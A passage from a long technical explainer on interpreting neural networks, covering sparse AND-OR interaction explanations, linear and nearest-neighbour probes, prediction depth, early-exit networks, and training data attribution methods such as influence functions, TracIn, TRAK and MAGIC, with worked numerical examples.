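Here δ is a correction to the exponent, and η is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. This limit grows only as a power of n, while the number of possible sets grows exponentially with n. But if the effects nearly cancel, η is close to zero and the limit becomes much weaker.

Ren and colleagues checked the result on three language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. Each sentence has 1,024 possible AND effects, and they counted those above 5 per cent of the largest.

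| Model | Sentences that meet the second condition | Average number of large effects | Average theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

Sentences that broke the second condition had more large effects, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every case in which effects are sparse. Its limit is also several times higher than the actual counts, and the group's papers disagree about how fast it grows. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, give an exponent of 1.9 to 2.2, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues give 0.9 to 1.2. (Both papers are mainly about how interactions change in two phases of training.)

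Some tasks have no sparse formula. Ren and colleagues give the example of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, where changing any digit changes the answer. Random noise in the outputs also destroys sparsity. The joint effect of ten parts combines 1,024 outputs, so the variance of its noise is about 1,024 times that of a single output. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes a correction that estimates a small noise term and removes it before computing the effects.

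The group has since replaced the first and third conditions with a requirement that the average output rise smoothly as more parts become visible (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*). Their limit also depends on how much the effects cancel, which they measured but did not derive. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 curves of average output and reported the value that 95 per cent of them stayed below. That value therefore describes most such curves but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

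### How well the short formulas fit

Zhang and colleagues tested the combined AND-OR formula on four convolutional networks (VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet), on language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 sentences and 100 motorbike shapes. Each motorbike shape had nine parts, and each picture or sentence had ten, which allows about 2,000 effects.

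The average number of large effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks, and larger models didn't have noticeably more. The 100 largest effects, plus a constant, accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the outputs when parts of the input were masked.

The procedure searches for a sparse formula, so some sparsity is built in. Still, it could not match 1,024 random outputs this closely with only 100 effects, so the result reflects a regularity in the networks. It is less clear how much of the fit depends on combinations. If the score mostly rises as more of the input becomes visible, a sum of ten single-part effects might already fit well. Comparing the fit of that sum with the fit of the full formula would show what the joint effects add.

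For pictures, the ten parts also cover less than half of the image. The researchers divided the activations of an early layer into 25 blocks and masked only the ten most active, so the other 15 stayed visible even in the "fully masked" state. Suppose the output depends on a wheel and a window together, but the window lies in one of those 15 blocks. Masking the wheel removes the joint effect, so the formula attributes all of it to the wheel.

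### Is it only a mathematical transformation?

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023), from the same group, acknowledged that the effects might merely rewrite the output without representing anything the network had learned. They reasoned that meaningless effects would not recur, and tested this on small networks for tabular data, images and 3D shapes.

For each class, a list of 30 to 100 sets of input parts usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the large effects in individual inputs. Between 50 and 95 per cent of the large effects in one network were also large in another network trained for the same task, compared with less than 5 per cent for randomly chosen sets. When Li and Zhang gave some training examples wrong labels, fewer effects recurred across inputs.

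These results are good evidence that the effects aren't arbitrary. They are weaker evidence about how the networks work, because the method uses only outputs, and different networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

In the small network from the first section, for example, two units together produce the interaction of −3. The formula x1 − 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5 gives the same score as the network for each of the four combinations of absent and present inputs, so it has the same effects, but a single unit produces the −3.

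Ren, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no explicit unit in the network represents an AND relationship. They also criticise other simplified models because matching a network's outputs doesn't guarantee the same reasoning. They consider their own formula faithful because a few effects match the outputs on every masked input and recur across inputs. This makes the formula a better summary of the outputs, but their criticism of other models applies to it too.

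Zhang and colleagues go further in their 2026 overview, suggesting that interactions may be more fundamental than individual units because interactions carry over between models and units don't. But part of this difference comes from what is being compared. Two networks trained for the same task can be expected to give similar outputs, but there is no reason to expect them to store the same feature in the same unit. Zhang and colleagues also concede that AND-OR interactions aren't the only possible representation and aren't fully equivalent to the function a network computes.

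*HarsanyiNet* (2023) builds a network with units that match the interactions. Each of these units outputs zero if any of its input parts is masked, so it computes an AND directly. *Do ResNets Route?* (2026) analyzes ordinary networks with skip connections by switching whole internal branches on and off instead of input parts, so its interactions describe how internal components combine.

### The choice of formula

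Researchers outside the group have also found that masked outputs have short descriptions, but not only in terms of AND and OR. *SPEX* (2025) describes the outputs of language models with XOR terms. An XOR term is positive if an even number of the parts in its set are masked, and negative otherwise. For the car, the output is

1.375 ± 1.125 ± 0.875 ± 0.625

where the signs depend on the wheel, the window and the pair. With everything visible, all the signs are positive and the total is 4. The term for the pair is 0.625, although the AND effect was 2.5, so the size of an interaction depends on the formula as well as on the network.

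SPEX reports that these terms are also sparse, and that most involve few parts. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), about 200 of them were often enough to describe a model's outputs in sentiment classification and image captioning. These results support the idea that outputs depend on relatively few combinations, but they mean that a good fit alone can't show that AND and OR are the basic operations a network itself uses.

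### The choice of parts and baselines

Computing every effect soon becomes impractical because each extra part doubles the number of network runs. Ten parts need 1,024 runs and 25 need about 34 million, which Zhang and colleagues call intractable. To cover all 25 blocks of a picture, they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 parts, which need 8,192 runs.

Sparsity can reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) describes an algorithm for AND effects that needs a number of runs proportional to K·t·log n, where K is the number of nonzero effects and t is the largest number of parts in any of them. The algorithm depends on the effects being sparse and involving few parts, so it can't establish either property for a network where nobody has checked.

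Larger parts reduce the amount of computation but change which interactions can be found. If a researcher treats the wheel and window as one part, their joint effect of 2.5 is no longer measured separately and is included in a single effect of 4. The group's researchers chose the phrases in their sentences by hand, and used labelled components, such as the seat and front wheel, for the motorbikes. Dividing the same input differently could produce a different list of interactions.

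The effects also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces an absent input. In the small network, changing the baseline from 0 to 0.5 changes the effect of x1 from 1 to −0.5, the effect of x2 from 0 to −1 and the joint effect from −3 to −0.5. x1 now appears to lower the score instead of raising it, even though the network and the complete input haven't changed.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows that this choice can matter a lot for a trained network. In tests on small graphs, replacing masked nodes with average values gave outputs with a typical spread of about 0.2. Replacing them with ones raised the spread to about 6.5, and the method estimated joint effects less accurately. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that different ways of masking may emphasise different aspects of a network.

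Li and Zhang used average values as the baseline for most of their datasets, black for handwritten digits, and the centre of the shape for three-dimensional points. According to Ren and colleagues, the group has also chosen baselines for sparsity, meaning that they lead to fewer large effects. This can make an explanation shorter, but the sparsity then comes partly from the choice of baseline. The result would be more convincing if the same combinations remained important under several reasonable baselines and divisions of the input.

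## At which layer is the class settled?

Masking parts of an input shows which parts the output depends on, but not at which layer the network settles on a class. To find that layer, researchers read a provisional answer from each layer and look for the point after which it stops changing. Perplexity falls with depth, from about one on/off pattern per image to about one per class, which suggests that in small networks this point can come well before the last layer.

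### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes in their standard, linear form. From a layer's activations h, a linear probe computes

class probabilities = softmax(W·h + b)

Training a probe changes only its W and b, not the network. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network for ImageNet, the probes' error rate was 0.99 at the input, 0.76 after the seventh of 16 blocks, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. Between neighbouring blocks it rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77.

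Later layers contain no more information about the class than earlier ones, because each layer computes its output from what earlier layers pass on. The layers change the form of this information until linear boundaries can separate the classes. A linear probe measures how well such boundaries separate the classes at a given layer.

In a small convolutional network for MNIST with random, untrained weights, probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across its layers. A drop in error from one layer to the next is therefore not always a result of training.

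The probe's design also affects the result. To keep the ResNet-50 probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each filter's map of activity to a single number. This removed information about where in the picture the filter responded, which may account for some of the probes' error in the early layers.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A more serious weakness is that the network may never use the information a probe reads (see the first section). Most tests for this come from research on language.

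In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained a probe to predict it. A network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5.

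The choice of measure can change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, since *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one.

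In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors.

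The most direct test is to remove the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well the language model BERT still predicted words. Its accuracy before any deletion was about 94 per cent. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

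| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could easily detect phrase boundaries in BERT, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in an earlier layer. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance to the model.

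Their deletion method is imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property. Two newer methods that remove less unrelated information passed the same comparison with random directions.

Replacing information in one layer can also show how long it lasts in later layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) tested this in a vision transformer by replacing information about objects' distance from the camera. After a replacement in layer 8, 76 per cent of the effect remained one layer later, compared with only 12 per cent after a replacement in layer 1. Later layers had overwritten most of the early signal and computed distance again, so information that can be read from an early layer may not be what reaches the output. The experiment did not test whether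 information about the class is also overwritten and recomputed.

### Prediction depth

An average error rate doesn't show when the answer for a particular image stops changing. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, defined a measure for this, called prediction depth:

1. Record the activations of all training images at the input, after selected layers and after the softmax.
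2. At each of these points, find the 30 training images with the activations closest to those of the image in question. Their most common label is the probe's answer.
3. The prediction depth is the first layer from which this answer and all later ones match the network's output.

Suppose a network has five layers and outputs "dog". The 30 neighbours after each layer might have these labels:

| Layer | Dogs | Cats | Probe's answer |
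|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 | dog |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | cat |
| 3 | 9 | 21 | cat |
| 4 | 21 | 9 | dog |
| 5 | 29 | 1 | dog |

The prediction depth is 4. The answer after layer 1 is also "dog", but it doesn't count because the next two answers are not "dog". It doesn't matter whether the picture really shows a dog, because the answers are compared with the network's output.

Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each with a different random tenth of the training images held out, and 25 more on the full training set.

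An image's depth was highly consistent across seeds and architectures. ResNet18 and VGG16, both convolutional, agreed more closely with each other than VGG16 did with the fully connected network. Some of this agreement probably comes from the images rather than the networks. Most Fashion-MNIST images had a depth of zero, meaning comparing raw pixels already gave the final answer and no later probe changed it.

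Networks were more likely to classify low-depth images correctly, and different networks agreed about them more often. An image's depth in one ResNet18 predicted how much 24 others would agree about it. Networks also tended to learn low-depth images earlier in training.

Images with low depth also tended to have large margins. The output margin is the gap between the two highest logits, and the input margin is the smallest change to the image that would change its predicted class. Across 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, an image's average depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of its output margin and −0.69 with the logarithm of its estimated input margin.

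To test the link, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to distinguish horses from deer in a way that doesn't reward large margins. The average output margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the probes separated the training images only in the last layers. But accuracy also fell, from 87.6 to 69.5 per cent, so the smaller margin may not have caused the later separation. They acknowledge that many unknown factors may have contributed.

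A network can settle confidently on the wrong class in an early layer. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) found a truck without a cabin that their VGG16 classified as a ship from a very early layer on. For some aeroplanes that people easily recognised, the network settled on a class only in late layers, and that class was wrong. The neighbouring training images suggested that it had confused a vapour trail with a bird's neck or leg.

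### One image, two depths

An image's depth can depend on whether the network trained on it. Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabelled "dog". If the network doesn't train on the picture, the picture's neighbours are cats from the early layers on and the network outputs "cat", so the depth is low. If the network trains on the picture and memorises the label, it outputs "dog". The picture's neighbours in the early layers are still cats, so the probes agree with the output only near the last layer, and the depth is high.

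Baldock and colleagues use the two depths to distinguish four kinds of image, here with examples from the "bird" class of CIFAR-10:

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Kind of image | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | easy | small garden birds |
| low | high | looks like another class | birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
| high | low | ambiguous unless the label is given | ostriches |
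| high | high | ambiguous | unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

In the third group, early layers tend to place a held-out image with its true class, and later layers move it to another class. On the 100 most extreme examples, ResNet18 was right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the probe after layer 4.

This has limited practical use, because finding these images requires knowing their depth in training, and therefore their correct labels. The selection also favours the early probe, because a low depth in training means that early neighbours already share the image's true class. Still, the result shows that later layers can undo a correct provisional answer.

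### Vision transformers and the choice of reader

Recent work on vision transformers describes concepts building up gradually across layers. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled units layer by layer and found that concepts become more numerous and more complex with depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced the features for one picture of a Granny Smith apple. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9 and lasted to the end of the network, where it dominated the decision.

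Instead of training a probe, researchers can also apply the network's own final classifier to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used it on ViT-B/16 in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. Further training on blurred pictures raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9 to as much as 75.3 per cent, and the correct class first scored highest in an earlier layer than before. But another class can still overtake it in a later layer. In the five-layer example, if the picture shows a dog, the correct class first scores highest in layer 1 but isn't settled until layer 4.

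The final classifier may also give wrong answers when applied to earlier layers, because it was trained only on the last one. *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning* (2025) compared two ways of decoding the layers of TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of tables. Accuracy matched the final layer's from as early as layer 5 when each layer had its own trained decoder, but it was much lower when the final decoder was applied to earlier layers. Since the layers were the same in both cases, the final decoder made the class appear to be settled later than it was.

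*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) follows individual predictions through 24 layers of models for tabular data, using a rule similar to the one for prediction depth. Many predictions settle early, while others change class in middle or late layers, and the proportions vary widely between datasets. A prediction that went dog, cat, cat, dog, dog over successive layers would be what the paper calls a transient switch, because it leaves the final class and then returns to it.

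### Stopping early

Early-exit networks are a practical test of whether later layers are needed. They have extra classifiers partway through, and processing stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. *BranchyNet* (2017) reported that this made networks two to six times faster.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added six classifiers to existing network designs, at points between about 15 and 90 per cent of the full computation. Stopping early at one of these classifiers cut the average computation by more than half on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, without losing accuracy. The table shows accuracy on Tiny ImageNet in per cent. In every case the most accurate added classifier was the last one, at about 90 per cent of the computation.

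| Network | Original network | Best added classifier, original weights frozen | Best added classifier, all weights trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| MobileNet | 59.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9 | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3 | 54.6 | 62.2 |

Only the frozen versions test the original network. In VGG-16, the last tenth of the computation added nothing to accuracy, while in Wide ResNet, exiting before that point lowered accuracy by almost six points. Training the network and its exits together removes that loss, but it also changes the network so that the class can be read earlier.

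Kaya and colleagues also found that for up to half of a network's errors, at least one added classifier had been right, which they call overthinking. The figure overstates how many errors stopping earlier could fix, because only one of six answers has to be correct and nobody knows in advance which one to trust. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) similarly found that classifiers on different layers misclassify largely different images. Layers before the last usually worked best for its task of telling generated images from real ones.

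Early exits still save computation in recent designs. *Adaptive AI* (2026) trained a MobileNetV2 with four exits on 100 ImageNet classes, and accuracy at the exits was 34.6, 54.8, 77.8 and 80.3 per cent. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the network used 41 per cent fewer operations than a full pass and lost about one point of accuracy. Most pictures therefore don't need every layer, but many need more than the first few, since accuracy at the early exits was low.

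An exit can also do some of the later layers' computation. *FREE* (2025) found that simple classifiers performed poorly on the middle layers of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. Performance improved when each exit was given a transformer layer trained to imitate the final layer. This shows that a shorter network can be good enough, but not that the original network had already settled its answer at that point.

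### A property of the network or of the probe?

The layer at which a class counts as settled depends on the type of probe. Baldock and colleagues considered using linear probes to measure prediction depth, but in VGG16 a linear probe could separate all the CIFAR-10 training images after the first convolution, so by that standard every image's class is settled almost immediately. Their nearest-neighbour probes put many of the same images much deeper, because they require images of a class to lie close together rather than just on the same side of a boundary.

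The layer at which a class counts as settled depends on how powerful the probe is allowed to be. The rest of the network can serve as a probe, and it always gives the network's final class from any layer, even from the raw pixels. With no limit on the probe's power, every decision would therefore count as settled at the input. Limiting the probe's power moves that point to a later layer.

The layer at which the class counts as settled also depends on the stopping rule. In the five-layer example, "dog" first leads at layer 1 and stays ahead from layer 4, but a rule that requires 80 per cent of the neighbours to agree would not be met until layer 5.

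The order in which images settle is more plausibly a property of the network. With one kind of probe and one rule, some images consistently settle before others, and this order correlates with margins, which researchers calculate without a probe. But the order also reflects how closely the images resemble one another before the network processes them.

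## Which training examples taught the network a given decision?

A network trained on a mislabelled picture may settle on a different class, and at a different layer, than it would have without that picture. Training data attribution estimates effects of this kind for any prediction and any training example. Its basic task is to estimate what the network would predict if the example had been missing from the training data.

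The direct way to test whether a training example taught the network a decision is to delete the example, train again and compare the two networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so testing each one this way takes 50,000 more training runs. The weight update that an example causes in a ReLU unit doesn't settle the question, because later steps may undo the change and other examples may teach the same thing.

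### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics that estimates, without retraining, the effect of deleting a training example. Suppose training has found the network weights that minimise R, the average loss over the n training examples. Giving one example z a small extra weight ε changes the training objective to R + ε·L(z), where L(z) is the loss on z.

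1. At the old minimum, the gradient of R is zero.
2. At the new minimum, the gradient of R plus ε times the gradient of L(z) is zero.
3. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R changes from zero to about H·Δ. H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, also called the Hessian, and it records how each weight's gradient changes as each other weight changes.
4. Therefore H·Δ + ε·∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(z).
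5. Moving the weights by Δ changes the loss on a test example by about ∇L(test)ᵀ·Δ, the sum of each weight's gradient times its change.

The test loss therefore changes at the rate

−∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

per unit of extra weight on z. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the test loss by about (1/n)·∇L(test)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇L(z). If this number is positive, the example was helping.

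An example has more influence if the network fits it badly, because its gradient is then large. It also has more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that barely raises the loss on the other examples, which H⁻¹ measures. Koh and Liang showed why H⁻¹ matters in a simple model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training 7 seemed to help with a test 7, but the full formula showed that many of them were harmful.

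### A worked example

Suppose we fit a single number θ to the values 1, 2 and 6, with (θ − x)² as the loss for each value x. The best fit is the mean, 3. There, the gradient for the value 6 is 2·(3 − 6) = −6, and H is 2, so extra weight on 6 moves the fit at a rate of −(−6)/2 = 3. Removing 6 means ε = −1/3, so the estimated change is −1, which takes the fit from 3 to 2. Actually refitting to 1 and 2 gives their mean, 1.5.

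| Value removed | Mean of the other two | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 |

Every estimated change is a third too small because the formula uses the old H. The value 6 raised the fit, but it also supplied a third of the curvature, which limits how far the fit moves, so removing it lowers H from 2 to 4/3. With the new H, the formula gives a change of −1.5, which is exactly right.

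When we delete one of n examples, the estimated change in their mean is always (n − 1)/n of the true change. With 50,000 examples, the error is negligible for a single deletion, but not when we delete a large share of the data. If we delete both 1 and 2, the sum of their estimates predicts that the fit rises from 3 to 4, but it actually rises to 6.

The formula also treats the test loss as a linear function of θ. For a test value of 2, the loss at θ = 3 is 1, and the formula predicts that removing the training value 6 lowers it by 2, to −1. A squared error can't be negative, and the true loss after the removal is 0.25.

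### Cost and first tests

A network with a million weights has a Hessian, H, with a trillion entries, far too many to invert. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹·∇L(test) without building H, by repeatedly computing the product of H and a list of numbers. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this approximation once per test example, then combine the result with each training example's gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that the approximation often takes thousands of iterations. They also describe EK-FAC, a faster approximation that builds the curvature of each layer from two much smaller matrices.

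Koh and Liang checked the estimates against actual retraining. For a model with no hidden layers trained on MNIST, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely for the 500 most influential images. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not reached a minimum, which breaks an assumption of the derivation. After they added a constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible, the correlation between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images was still 0.86. But they began each retraining from the finished weights, so this test left out the differences that new random starting weights would cause.

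They also used influence to change predictions. With a network that separated dogs from fish, they altered a training image in the direction that should most increase the loss on a chosen test image, but too slightly for people to notice. They then retrained only the last layer, which is again a simple model for which the formula is reliable. They attacked 591 correct predictions separately, and altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped 57 per cent of them.

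### Adding up the training steps

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no Hessian. It credits a training example with the fall in test loss at every step that used the example. For small steps, this is approximately

TracIn(z, test) = Σ over steps that use z of η · ∇L(test)·∇L(z)

where η is the learning rate and both gradients come from the weights at that step.

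The training step in the first section updated only the last line of the small network, using the example (1, 0.25) with label A. The test example is (0.5, 1) with label B. For the weights on h1 and h2 and the constant, the gradients are −0.32·(0.75, 0.25, 1) for the training example and 0.38·(0, 0.5, 1) for the test example. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry, adding the products and multiplying the sum by the learning rate of 0.1 gives about −0.014. Because the result is negative, the step should raise the test loss by about 0.014, and it does, from 0.474 to 0.488. Garima and colleagues call a training example that raises the test loss an opponent, and one that lowers it a proponent.

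In practice, researchers save the weights at regular intervals and add up the gradient products at these checkpoints instead of replaying every step. This requires one gradient per example per checkpoint. Barez and colleagues warn that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also affects what the method finds. On CIFAR-10, it found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint, and trucks with a later one.

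To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions, with both methods restricted to the last layer. Finding mislabelled images is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test whether a method can predict the effect of removing an image from the training set. Mislabelled images have large gradients, so a method can find them without predicting that effect.

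TracIn also measures something different from other methods. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that it keeps the training set fixed and tracks the weights during training, whereas other methods estimate the effect of changing the training set. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contains copies. Deleting one of two identical photographs may change nothing, although the pair had a large effect. TracIn gives credit to both, but its scores don't predict the effect of deleting either one.

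### Learning from many retrained networks

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did the retraining on a huge scale. They trained 300,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the training images. For each test image they recorded the margin, here the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and fitted the formula

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images in that half

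with one weight per training image and a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A weight estimates how much including that image changes the margin on average.

Using the formula is much simpler than training a network, yet its predictions for new random halves had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average margin of the retrained networks. The researchers also used it to find fragile predictions. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, 0.4 per cent of the training set, was enough to make the retrained networks misclassify the image. When the researchers relabelled training images instead of removing them, 35 were enough.

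The drawback is the amount of computation. At the reported speed of 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, training the 300,000 networks takes at most a week and a half, but only because each one trains in 17 seconds. Repeating this for a large network is infeasible.

TRAK is a cheaper substitute from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. It works as follows:

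1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. Each example is then described by a gradient, which shows how the network's output for it would respond to a change in each weight.
2. Compress these gradients, which may have millions of entries, by multiplying them by a random matrix. This approximately preserves how similar they are to one another.
3. Apply a known formula for simple linear classifiers. Up to averaging, the score of training example i is φ(test)ᵀ·(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹·φ(i)·(1 − p(i)), where φ is a compressed gradient, Φ holds those of all training examples, and p(i) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i.
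4. Average over several networks trained on random subsets.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

The formula resembles the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of H.

Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score, now a common test. They retrain networks on random subsets of the data and predict each network's output by adding up the scores a method gives to the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which is 1 if the order is perfect and around 0 if the predictions are useless. Because only the order counts, a method can do well and still get the sizes wrong. For example, the influence estimates for 1, 2 and 6 put the three removals in the right order, although every estimated change is a third too small.

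On image and text classifiers, TRAK scored about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. It was about as fast as influence functions and TracIn and predicted the retrained networks' outputs much better than either.

### Differentiating through the training run

The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum. Unrolling drops this assumption and calculates how a small change in an example's weight would carry through every training step. Write r for the effect on the network's weights so far. At each step,

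new r = r − η·(H of the batch)·r + η·(gradient of z, if the batch contains z)/(batch size)

where r measures the response to reducing the weight of z. The middle term accounts for the way an early change alters the gradients at later steps, which TracIn leaves out.

Starting from θ = 0, one gradient step on the earlier values 1, 2 and 6 with a learning rate of 0.25 moves the fit to 1.5. Without the contribution from 6, the same step moves the fit only to 0.5, so the true effect of removing 6 is −1. Unrolling gives exactly −1, while the influence function, applied at 1.5 as if training had finished there, gives −1.5. If training continues, the unrolled estimate goes to −1.25, stays there for a step and then returns towards −1, which is the influence function's estimate at the minimum.

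Unrolling can account for the learning-rate schedule and for when an example appeared in training, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. But a direct calculation needs information from every training step. Their method, SOURCE, reduces the computation by dividing the run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as steady within each one. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also describes this approximation.

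Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative exactly. They work backwards through the whole training run to get the influence of every training example on one chosen output. To test the predictions, they removed random sets of 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and retrained with the same starting weights and data order, so that only the removal could change the result. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

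Some of that gap arises because earlier methods predict the average over many training runs, while this test uses one particular run. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a proportionately larger effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth and need adjusting first. MAGIC's predictions also get worse as more of the training data is removed, as expected of a linear extrapolation. Within those limits, the result shows that the effect of small deletions on a deep network can be close to additive.

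### Do influence functions fail on deep networks?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks, often wrong for ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy depended on the network's depth and width, the penalty for large weights during training, and even the choice of test example.

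The reason is less clear. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments, including the procedures for validating the estimates. Zhu and Cangelosi also cite *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) on the mismatch between the estimates and retraining. The sources of this mismatch include different starting weights and the many valleys in a deep network's loss. The estimates may still agree with the proximal Bregman response function, which describes what happens if the network adjusts to the deletion while staying close to its present weights and predictions. On this view, the formula gives a reasonable estimate of that narrower effect, but not of what would have happened if the network had been trained without the example.

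How accurate an influence estimate appears depends heavily on the test. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) estimated influence by simulating a few hundred extra training steps for each example. On a small MNIST network, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.02 with the effects of deleting single images, but a linear datamodeling score of 0.49. Both results matched or exceeded those of the best existing methods.

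Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that deleting single examples is "not broken, just noisy" as a test. Training with different random seeds produces a distribution of outputs, and deleting an example shifts that distribution. Suppose an output has a standard deviation of 1 across runs, and deleting one image shifts its average by 0.01. Detecting that shift with reasonable confidence takes about 80,000 runs with the image and 80,000 without it. The difference between one run with the image and one without it is mostly due to the seeds, so even a perfect estimate of the average shift would correlate poorly with that difference.

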